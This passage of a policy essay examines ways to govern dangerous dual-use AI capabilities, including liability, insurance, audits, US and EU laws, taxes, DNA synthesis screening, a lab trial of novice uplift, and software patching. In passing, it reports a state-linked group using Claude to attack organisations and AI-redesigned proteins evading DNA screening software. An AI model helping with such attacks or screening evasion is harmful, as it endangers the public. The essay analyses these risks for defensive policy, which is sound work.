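The United States could do little about foreign open models. Stout points out that US export rules generally do not cover freely published software, and that putting a developer on the Entity List would not stop an American from downloading its model. The president's emergency economic powers do not extend to "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked parts of an attempt to restrict TikTok.

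Governments have more influence before a model is released, at least over developers in their own countries. A developer can delay publishing a model but cannot take it back afterwards, which is a reason for caution. Barnett would act early because there may be no clear warning before it is too late. Delaying every model, though, would keep useful tools from defenders for no good reason, since attackers already have equivalents of most of them. Delay makes most sense for a model that would give the public a dangerous ability it cannot yet get elsewhere, and testers would have to establish this before the weights are published.

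## Liability, insurance, audits, licences and taxes

A developer that is free to publish its weights or sell to anyone still has to consider the possible costs. Liability makes it pay for harm afterwards, insurance turns that possible payment into a yearly premium, audits reveal how it manages its risks, and a tax raises the price of every sale. These measures don't forbid sales, but a licensing system does until the regulator is satisfied.

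### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a victim has to show that the seller failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American courts sometimes treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, a test that comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Suppose an $8 million safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so a company that left it out would be negligent by this test.

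Under strict liability, the seller pays for the harm however careful it was. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that this affects how much a company sells as well as how carefully it behaves. A company that has met the negligence standard owes nothing for the remaining risk, so it has no reason to sell less. A strictly liable company expects to pay for that risk, and may restrict the product to vetted customers or drop it. Under strict liability, courts also don't have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. But the seller of a dual-use model would pay for its misuse without being paid for most of the good it does, such as making software safer for people who never bought the model. Strict liability could therefore keep useful tools from people who defend against attacks.

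Both rules require a court to trace the harm to the seller. A developer can also argue that the criminal who used its model is responsible, and courts are more likely to accept this if the crime was hard to foresee. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the most advanced AI development should be treated as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. That would stretch a doctrine courts have mostly applied to activities such as blasting.

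The EU has gone further by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes companies strictly liable for harm from defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, so if ransomware shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a case but the hospital would not. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal to make negligence by AI companies easier to prove.

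### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm:

expected harm = 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

expected payment = 1% × $1 billion = $10 million at most

The firm bears only a tenth of the risk it creates. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Under strict liability, the $8 million safeguard would reduce the firm's expected payment by only $5 million, so the firm would do better without it. Under negligence, the safeguard would remove the firm's liability, and with it an expected payment of $10 million, so the firm would buy it. Limited assets can therefore weaken strict liability more than negligence, provided courts judge correctly what care was reasonable. If the safeguard cost $20 million, the firm would not buy it under either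 rule, although it would still prevent $50 million of expected harm.

The largest developers could pay for a $10 billion disaster, so the problem arises with them only when the harm is greater. It is worst with start-ups, subsidiaries with few assets, and anonymous sellers of criminal chatbots, who have almost nothing a court could seize.

Weil proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If the firm in the example also had a 50 per cent chance each year of a minor accident with the same cause, extra damages of $180 million for each one would add $90 million to its expected payments and close the gap. The proposal depends on small accidents being more common than disasters, which may be true of hacking but is less likely for engineered pathogens. American courts would also have to relax their usual requirement that punitive damages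 bear some proportion to the harm the victim suffered.

### What insurers will cover

A legislature could instead make companies carry insurance before they sell a dangerous capability. If the firm in the example needed $5 billion of cover, an insurer would expect to pay out $50 million a year and would charge at least that much. Halving the risk would save the firm about $25 million in premiums, so it would buy the safeguard at either price. But the insurer must be able to see the safeguard and estimate how much it helps. If it charges every developer the same, insurance gives them even less reason to be careful.

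American nuclear power offers a precedent. Under a law first passed in 1957, operators must carry private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The law also caps their liability at about that amount, so the public bears part of the risk of a very large accident.

Insurers are wary of AI because they have few past losses to calculate premiums from. They also worry that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at the same time. In November 2025 the Financial Times quoted an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that caused losses at 10,000 companies at once.

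Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. Many older policies don't mention AI, which leaves customers unsure whether they have cover.

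A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover for chatbot errors with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the start-up AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These products mainly protect businesses when AI they use or sell makes a mistake. They give much less protection to a developer whose customer uses its AI to attack someone else. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3 per cent of a $10 billion loss. If the law required $5 billion of cover and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban.

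### Approval before sale

A licensing system requires the seller to satisfy a regulator before earning anything from the product. Mark and Scher describe three American versions that could be adapted to AI. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it. The Food and Drug Administration monitors a drug from laboratory research through human trials and after approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one approval to build a reactor and another to operate it. An AI regulator could likewise require approval at more than one stage.

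The regulator must be able to tell what a model can do before it is widely used. Testers can show that a model writes exploits, but they can't prove that no customer will find a way around its safeguards. Regulators also tend to be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product but rarely notices when they delay a useful one. Delaying a model that finds software flaws would leave defenders exposed.

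China comes closest to general licensing. Since 2023, companies there have had to register public chatbots and similar services with the authorities and pass a security assessment, although this largely concerns political content. Neither the United States nor the EU requires approval of a general-purpose model before it goes on sale.

### Laws in force and on the way

American states have so far concentrated on disclosure and audits.

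| Law | Main requirement | Starts | Can it stop a sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit of large developers | Audits from January 2028 | Only if the developer has not registered |
| California SB 813 | State approves expert verifiers, whom developers may choose to hire | State must set rules by January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register | January 2029 | Only the sale of audits |
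| New York RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | January 2027 | Only if the developer has not registered |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Testing and risk reduction for the most capable models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes |

The Illinois and New York laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and place most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that, of the two laws, only Illinois's requires independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. The auditor does not decide whether a model is too dangerous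 to sell, so a developer whose plan allowed it to sell anyone access to a model that writes exploits could pass by following that plan.

The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Senate's version of the bill, tries to protect the auditor's independence by forbidding financial interests between the two companies and payment that depends on the findings. It also requires the developer to publish the report within 30 days, with sensitive details removed. Evidence from another industry suggests these rules may not be enough. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors were 80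 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

Two new California laws provide for AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, a state agency must designate organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to use these organisations, and an audit is relevant but not conclusive in a later lawsuit over harm. An early draft would have given approved developers a defence in such lawsuits, a much stronger reason to volunteer. The companion law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state law. Citizen Portal reported that the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry premature because there is no agreed way to judge an auditor's quality. The complaint is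 fair, but the registry does not open until 2029, and SB 813 requires the state to develop standards before then.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that legislators had already removed a requirement for outside audits. Large developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and may not operate in the state without filing a statement of who they are and who owns them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a developer could ignore the rule for a year by paying $365,000 and the fees. The Illinois bill contains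 a similar rule with the same daily penalty, and neither state's filing covers whether the developer's models are safe.

Other fines are also small. New York's amendment cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, as in the Illinois bill. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Only the state attorney general can seek these fines, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that both laws expressly deny victims a right to sue under them. Victims can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and a developer's failure to follow its own published plan would be useful evidence.

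The state laws also cover some dangerous capabilities better than others. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Expert help with a biological or chemical weapon counts, but according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a criminal who directs the attack himself therefore appears to fall outside that clause.

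The EU has much stronger powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report major incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine the model itself and require changes. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a dangerous one may already be on sale when the Commission acts, and a recall works only for hosted models.

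### Regulatory capture and barriers to entry

Critics fear that large developers will shape these rules to keep out competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Many people suspected this motive when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation, and the experts most often said that companies steer which issues governments discuss. A regulator may also need to hire people from the companies it supervises, because few others understand the technology.

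Industry pressure may be more likely to produce weak rules than rules that exclude competitors. A company trying to burden smaller rivals would want demanding rules, but New York legislators removed the audits and cut the fines. Technology trade associations also opposed SB 813, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, although its audits are voluntary. To address concerns about capture, supporters of regulation propose public reports, auditors whom the developer does not choose, and limits on officials moving to jobs in the industry.

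The cost to small companies is a more serious objection to licences than to audits of large developers. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) found that after Europe's privacy law took effect, about a third of the apps on Google Play disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps probably abused people's data, but useful ones disappeared too. The usual answer is to exempt small developers, as the American laws do. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The exemption protects competition, but it also exempts small sellers of undressing apps and criminal chatbots. Smaller models can also become dangerous as training methods improve.

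### Why a tax can work better than a ban, and when it cannot

Becker and colleagues argue that a tax can reduce consumption more than even the best-enforced ban. In the earlier example of their model of illegal goods, a ban raised the price from 100 to 175. If the government instead legalises the good, taxes it at 74 per unit and keeps the same penalties for anyone who evades the tax, legal sellers can charge 174, while untaxed sellers still need 175 to cover their risks. Customers buy from the legal sellers, consumption stays about the same, and the government collects 74 on each sale.

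The government could then raise the tax further, to 199, if it threatened untaxed sellers with enough enforcement to push their price to 300. Few people would sell illegally, so the government would rarely have to carry out the threat. Under a ban, the same level of enforcement would mean catching and imprisoning many more sellers. Becker and colleagues conclude that if demand is inelastic, the best tax reduces consumption more than the best-enforced ban.

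This result holds only if the government can punish sellers who avoid the tax, and fines do not deter those with no money. It also assumes that a ban alone does not deter many buyers, though the authors admit that the evidence is unclear. If legalising a product weakened public disapproval of it, a tax would lose some of its advantage. In their model, a product that does more harm than good at any level of use should be eliminated if enforcement costs nothing, so the model does not support a taxed trade in undressing apps.

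A tax is a particularly poor defence against a single catastrophic misuse. Suppose a hacking tool has 100,000 customers and a 1 per cent chance each year that one of them causes $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a tax to match it would be $1,000 per customer. Like the price rise from a ban, the tax might put off students and volunteer programmers but not a well-funded gang, so the risk would barely change. Officials would also have to guess the size of the risk, and setting the tax too low could be disastrous. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a fixed limit is safer than a tax when harm rises steeply with use and the government is unsure how sellers will respond.

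A tax on sales would also miss free models. The government could tax chips or rented computing instead, but a hospital would then pay as much as a criminal for the same amount of use. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer might pay almost nothing. A tax is better suited to hosted services whose harms are small, frequent and roughly proportional to use, because the developer already measures how much each customer buys.

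### Harm that nobody can trace

The victim of a break-in may never learn which model, if any, the attacker used. A hosted model's logs can help if investigators know which developer to ask, but the developer of an open-weight model has no record of how people use it. If investigators can't trace the attack to a model, liability puts little pressure on the seller, even one with enough money to pay damages.

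Courts have sometimes held manufacturers liable without proof of which one made the harmful product. In 1980 California's supreme court ruled on a case brought by a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy. Many companies had made identical versions of the drug, so the court allowed her to recover damages from each manufacturer according to its market share. AI models differ far more than those pills did, so under the same rule a careful developer with many customers could pay for harm caused by a careless one. The publisher of a free model would have no sales from which to calculate a share.

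A compensation fund would avoid some of this difficulty. The United States has one for oil spills, financed largely by a tax on each barrel of oil. It can pay for a clean-up when the polluter is unknown or can't afford it. A levy on AI developers could similarly help victims of attacks. But if every developer paid the same rate, none would save money by being more careful. The government could charge less to developers with better safeguards, but its auditors would then have to test how well those safeguards work, not just check that a company has followed its own plan, as in Illinois.

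## Screening other inputs and strengthening defences

Someone with a dangerous AI capability usually needs something else to do harm with it, such as chemicals or an unpatched target. Sytsma recommends using the delay created by controls on models to work on these other inputs, because some may remain scarce and governable after the models no longer are.

Ransomware gangs, for example, can write their software with an open-weight model, but they still have to collect the ransom, usually in cryptocurrency that they must later exchange for ordinary money. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, estimated that ransom payments fell by about a third, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. It credited police action against large gangs and the growing number of victims who refused to pay, neither of which depended on what models the gangs could use.

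### How a supplier screens an order for DNA

Governments and companies have taken this approach furthest with synthetic DNA. For decades, biologists have been able to send a DNA sequence to a company and receive the molecule by post. Suppliers can now make pieces long enough to contain whole genes, and a skilled laboratory can assemble these into the complete genome of a virus. Someone without a sample of a dangerous virus could try to build it this way, so the supplier may be the last party able to stop them.

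Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his company and other responsible suppliers use software to compare each DNA order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, called a sequence of concern, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends that anyone who transfers such DNA check the recipient and keep a record.

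Screening DNA orders burdens legitimate users less than vetting an AI model's customers, because only the few whose orders match something dangerous face close investigation. A DNA sequence is also much easier to classify than a request to a model for help with a virus. But screening works best when a threat resembles one biologists already know. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function without looking like the original.

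### Who has to screen

Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening procedure that nobody enforces. Screening costs money and delays orders, and a company that skips it may win customers that a careful rival turns away. Gammack therefore wants the government to make screening compulsory. Industries rarely ask for such rules, but this one would also protect his company from cheaper competitors.

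The American government's first DNA screening rules, in 2024, relied on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. Suppliers' duties included screening orders and customers, reporting suspicious orders, and stating publicly or to the customer that they followed the rules (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). They could choose their own screening software. A stricter standard, which required screening for dangerous functions as well as resemblance to known threats, was due on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance eleven days before that date.

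On 5 November the White House replaced these rules with a national policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen all but the shortest sequences with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New synthesisers must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

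The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding, and that a later president could revise the whole scheme.

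Its largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Two bills in Congress would close this gap. The Senate version would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term.

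Other governments have moved more slowly. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU, but it has no legal force until the Parliament and national governments agree on a text. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only in its own country would have no such reason to screen.

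### How well screening works

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and his colleagues tested DNA suppliers by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's agreement. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the companies sent the fragments. This is a poor result for the industry, although the people placing the orders were experts in how screening works, and a criminal would still have had to turn the fragments into a virus.

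*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) tested four screening programs on DNA sequences for more than 70,000 AI-altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins. The programs missed many of them. The researchers told the software's suppliers before publishing, and after an update the programs caught an average of 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many of the altered versions would have been dangerous. It does show that defenders can repair a weakness in screening within months if somebody finds it early and keeps it confidential.

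Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied to the suppliers that screen, a malicious customer who picked a company at random would meet a refusal about 72 per cent of the time:

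80% × 90% = 72%

A customer who knew which companies did not screen orders could avoid screening entirely, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. Reporting refused orders matters for a similar reason. If the 28 per cent chance of success were the same each time, someone who could try five companies without consequences would have an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the first refusal were reported and led to a visit from the FBI, that person might get only one try.

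Some gaps would remain even if every supplier screened perfectly. Each supplier sees only its own orders, and many older benchtop machines have no screening. According to 王, the new policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take these machines back. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, notes in the same article that synthesis is not the only way to alter a pathogen. Screening is more likely to stop a person with limited skills than a government laboratory, which may not need a commercial supplier.

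### How far AI can replace laboratory skill

A person who gets the materials must also know how to use them. Much of what biologists know is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing and would struggle to write it down. Some researchers expected this to protect society from people with a capable chatbot but no training. Others pointed to the models' test scores. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

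Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this question directly in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Participants were trained only in safety and how to use a chatbot. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

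Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single model, which fits the view that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The headline result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a difference of one person could easily be luck. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written by the team that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues estimate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The finer measures mostly favoured AI. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, about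 six days sooner than the others, of whom 55 per cent succeeded. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.6, so the trial does not rule out a small reduction in the chance of success or a considerable increase.

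The trial provides even less evidence about the models of 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. They report that 2026 models do better on such questions. Bad advice, which new models can correct, was therefore part of what held the novices back, along with a lack of practice. Another trial is needed to find out whether novices could act on better advice, and nobody seems to have published one with newer models.

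The trial also left out people with some training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. But it made the task easier than a real attack by providing the laboratory, the equipment and all the materials. An attacker working alone would have to set up a laboratory and get past the DNA suppliers before reaching the stage at which about 94 per cent of the participants failed.

### Using the delay to prepare

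Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone. During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. To lengthen it, she suggests that developers hold back the newest models for a while and that testers learn to predict dangerous capabilities before a model has them. The preparation need not involve AI. For biology, her examples include DNA screening, stores of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and vaccines that work against many strains.

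She prefers this to a permanent ban mainly because the ban would have to become more intrusive every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, so that inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear controls were enormously costly even though uranium was a physical bottleneck that inspectors could monitor. Synthetic DNA is a similar bottleneck, at least while most laboratories still buy it from companies.

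Toner thought in 2025 that society had already entered the adaptation buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of giving such help. The laboratory trial suggests that models from the summer of 2025 were not yet much help. Her advice does not depend on the exact date, because disease monitoring and vaccine factories take years to build.

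She admits the approach could fail. Several threats might arrive together, the preparations might take longer than the delay, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Better tools produced such a jump in Riegler and colleagues' very small model, and no restriction on new models would have prevented it.

A developer that delays a release also can't make a hospital replace its old computers in the meantime, or make a legislature fund NIST's new duties. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that society has to build its capacity to adapt in advance, and urges more work on adaptation as a complement to restricting models.

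### Finding, writing and installing patches

In software, preparing means finding a flaw, writing a patch and getting everyone to install it. AI has made the first step much faster and is improving the second. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them without human help. But a patch only protects the systems it is installed on, and installation depends on thousands of separate organisations.

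The best figures on how quickly organisations install patches predate the recent surge in discoveries of flaws. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws on an American government list of those that attackers are known to exploit. Bitsight, a company that measures security by scanning the internet, put the median for flaws on the same list at 174 days in 2024. Verizon's data probably came from better-run organisations. Both figures are for flaws that deserved urgent attention, so the typical delay is longer. Bitsight's median for other flaws was 621 days.

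If organisations fix the same share of the remaining flaws each day, these two rates leave the following proportions open to attack:

| Days after the patch | Still open if half are fixed in 55 days | Still open if half are fixed in 174 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 98% |
| 30 | 69% | 89% |
| 180 | 10% | 49% |

The first row matters most, because releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out how to exploit the flaw, and AI is well suited to this task. Mandiant, Google's security firm, found that attackers took 63 days on average to exploit a newly patched flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. A software maker that gets a restricted model six months early can use that time to write patches in secret. Once it releases them, its customers lose the advantage within days unless they update at once.

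Their position is less hopeless than the table suggests, because attackers exploit very few flaws. Researchers at Cyentia estimated in 2024 that attackers had exploited about 6 per cent of all published flaws. An organisation that quickly fixes the flaws attackers are likely to use can leave most of the others until later. The difference between 174 and 621 days suggests that publishing a list of urgent flaws helps, although some of those flaws might have received attention anyway. Automatic updates help more, and phones and web browsers already install them within days. Hospital scanners and factory controls are harder to update, because their owners may be unable to switch them off or may need the manufacturer's approval for any change.

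Defenders as a whole do not seem to have kept up in 2026. The monthly number of exploited flaws rose roughly as fast as the number disclosed, and Project Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than software makers released patches. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that the immediate problem may be models that find weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them. If twice as many patches arrive each month and the same staff can install no more than before, the backlog will grow even if they are as careful as they were.

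Reported attacks suggest that ordinary precautions still work. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but broke into only a few. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that AI-run campaigns have so far relied on the same basic failings as other break-ins, including default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65, and that the models' activity was noisy and fairly easy to detect. The low price allows many more attempts, but a network with good passwords and someone monitoring alerts can withstand most of them. That may change as models improve. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, completed a simulated attack on a different, weakly defended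 network in one of ten attempts.

### Harms that defence cannot reach

Critics can cite all these delays as a reason not to rely on defence. Protection is also uneven. A bank can patch a software flaw in a day, while a village clinic might leave the same flaw for a year, and attackers can choose to target the clinic. DNA screening has the same weakness, because a malicious customer needs only one supplier that screens carelessly.

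For some harms there is hardly any defence to strengthen. A website can delete a fake sexual image within 48 hours, as American law now requires, but by then the victim's classmates may have seen it. A city cannot be made immune to nerve gas. Vaccines take time to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was exceptionally fast. An engineered virus that spread as quickly as Covid-19 could kill millions of people in those eleven months. In these cases, preventing harm depends mainly on restricting the capability or the materials.

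Unlike restrictions, defences keep working after a capability has spread. Patching a flaw in a server protects it from attacks on that flaw, whether the attacker uses a vetted model, a stolen account or no AI at all. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness partly because they help against natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones. A government that overestimated the danger from AI would still have better hospitals, but if it had banned a useful model, it would have given up the model's benefits for nothing.

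It is therefore reasonable to start with measures that are cheap and useful in any case, such as automatic updates and compulsory DNA screening. Governments might take a decade to build defences that work against an unfamiliar virus, such as cleaner indoor air and large stores of good masks. That would be far longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models.
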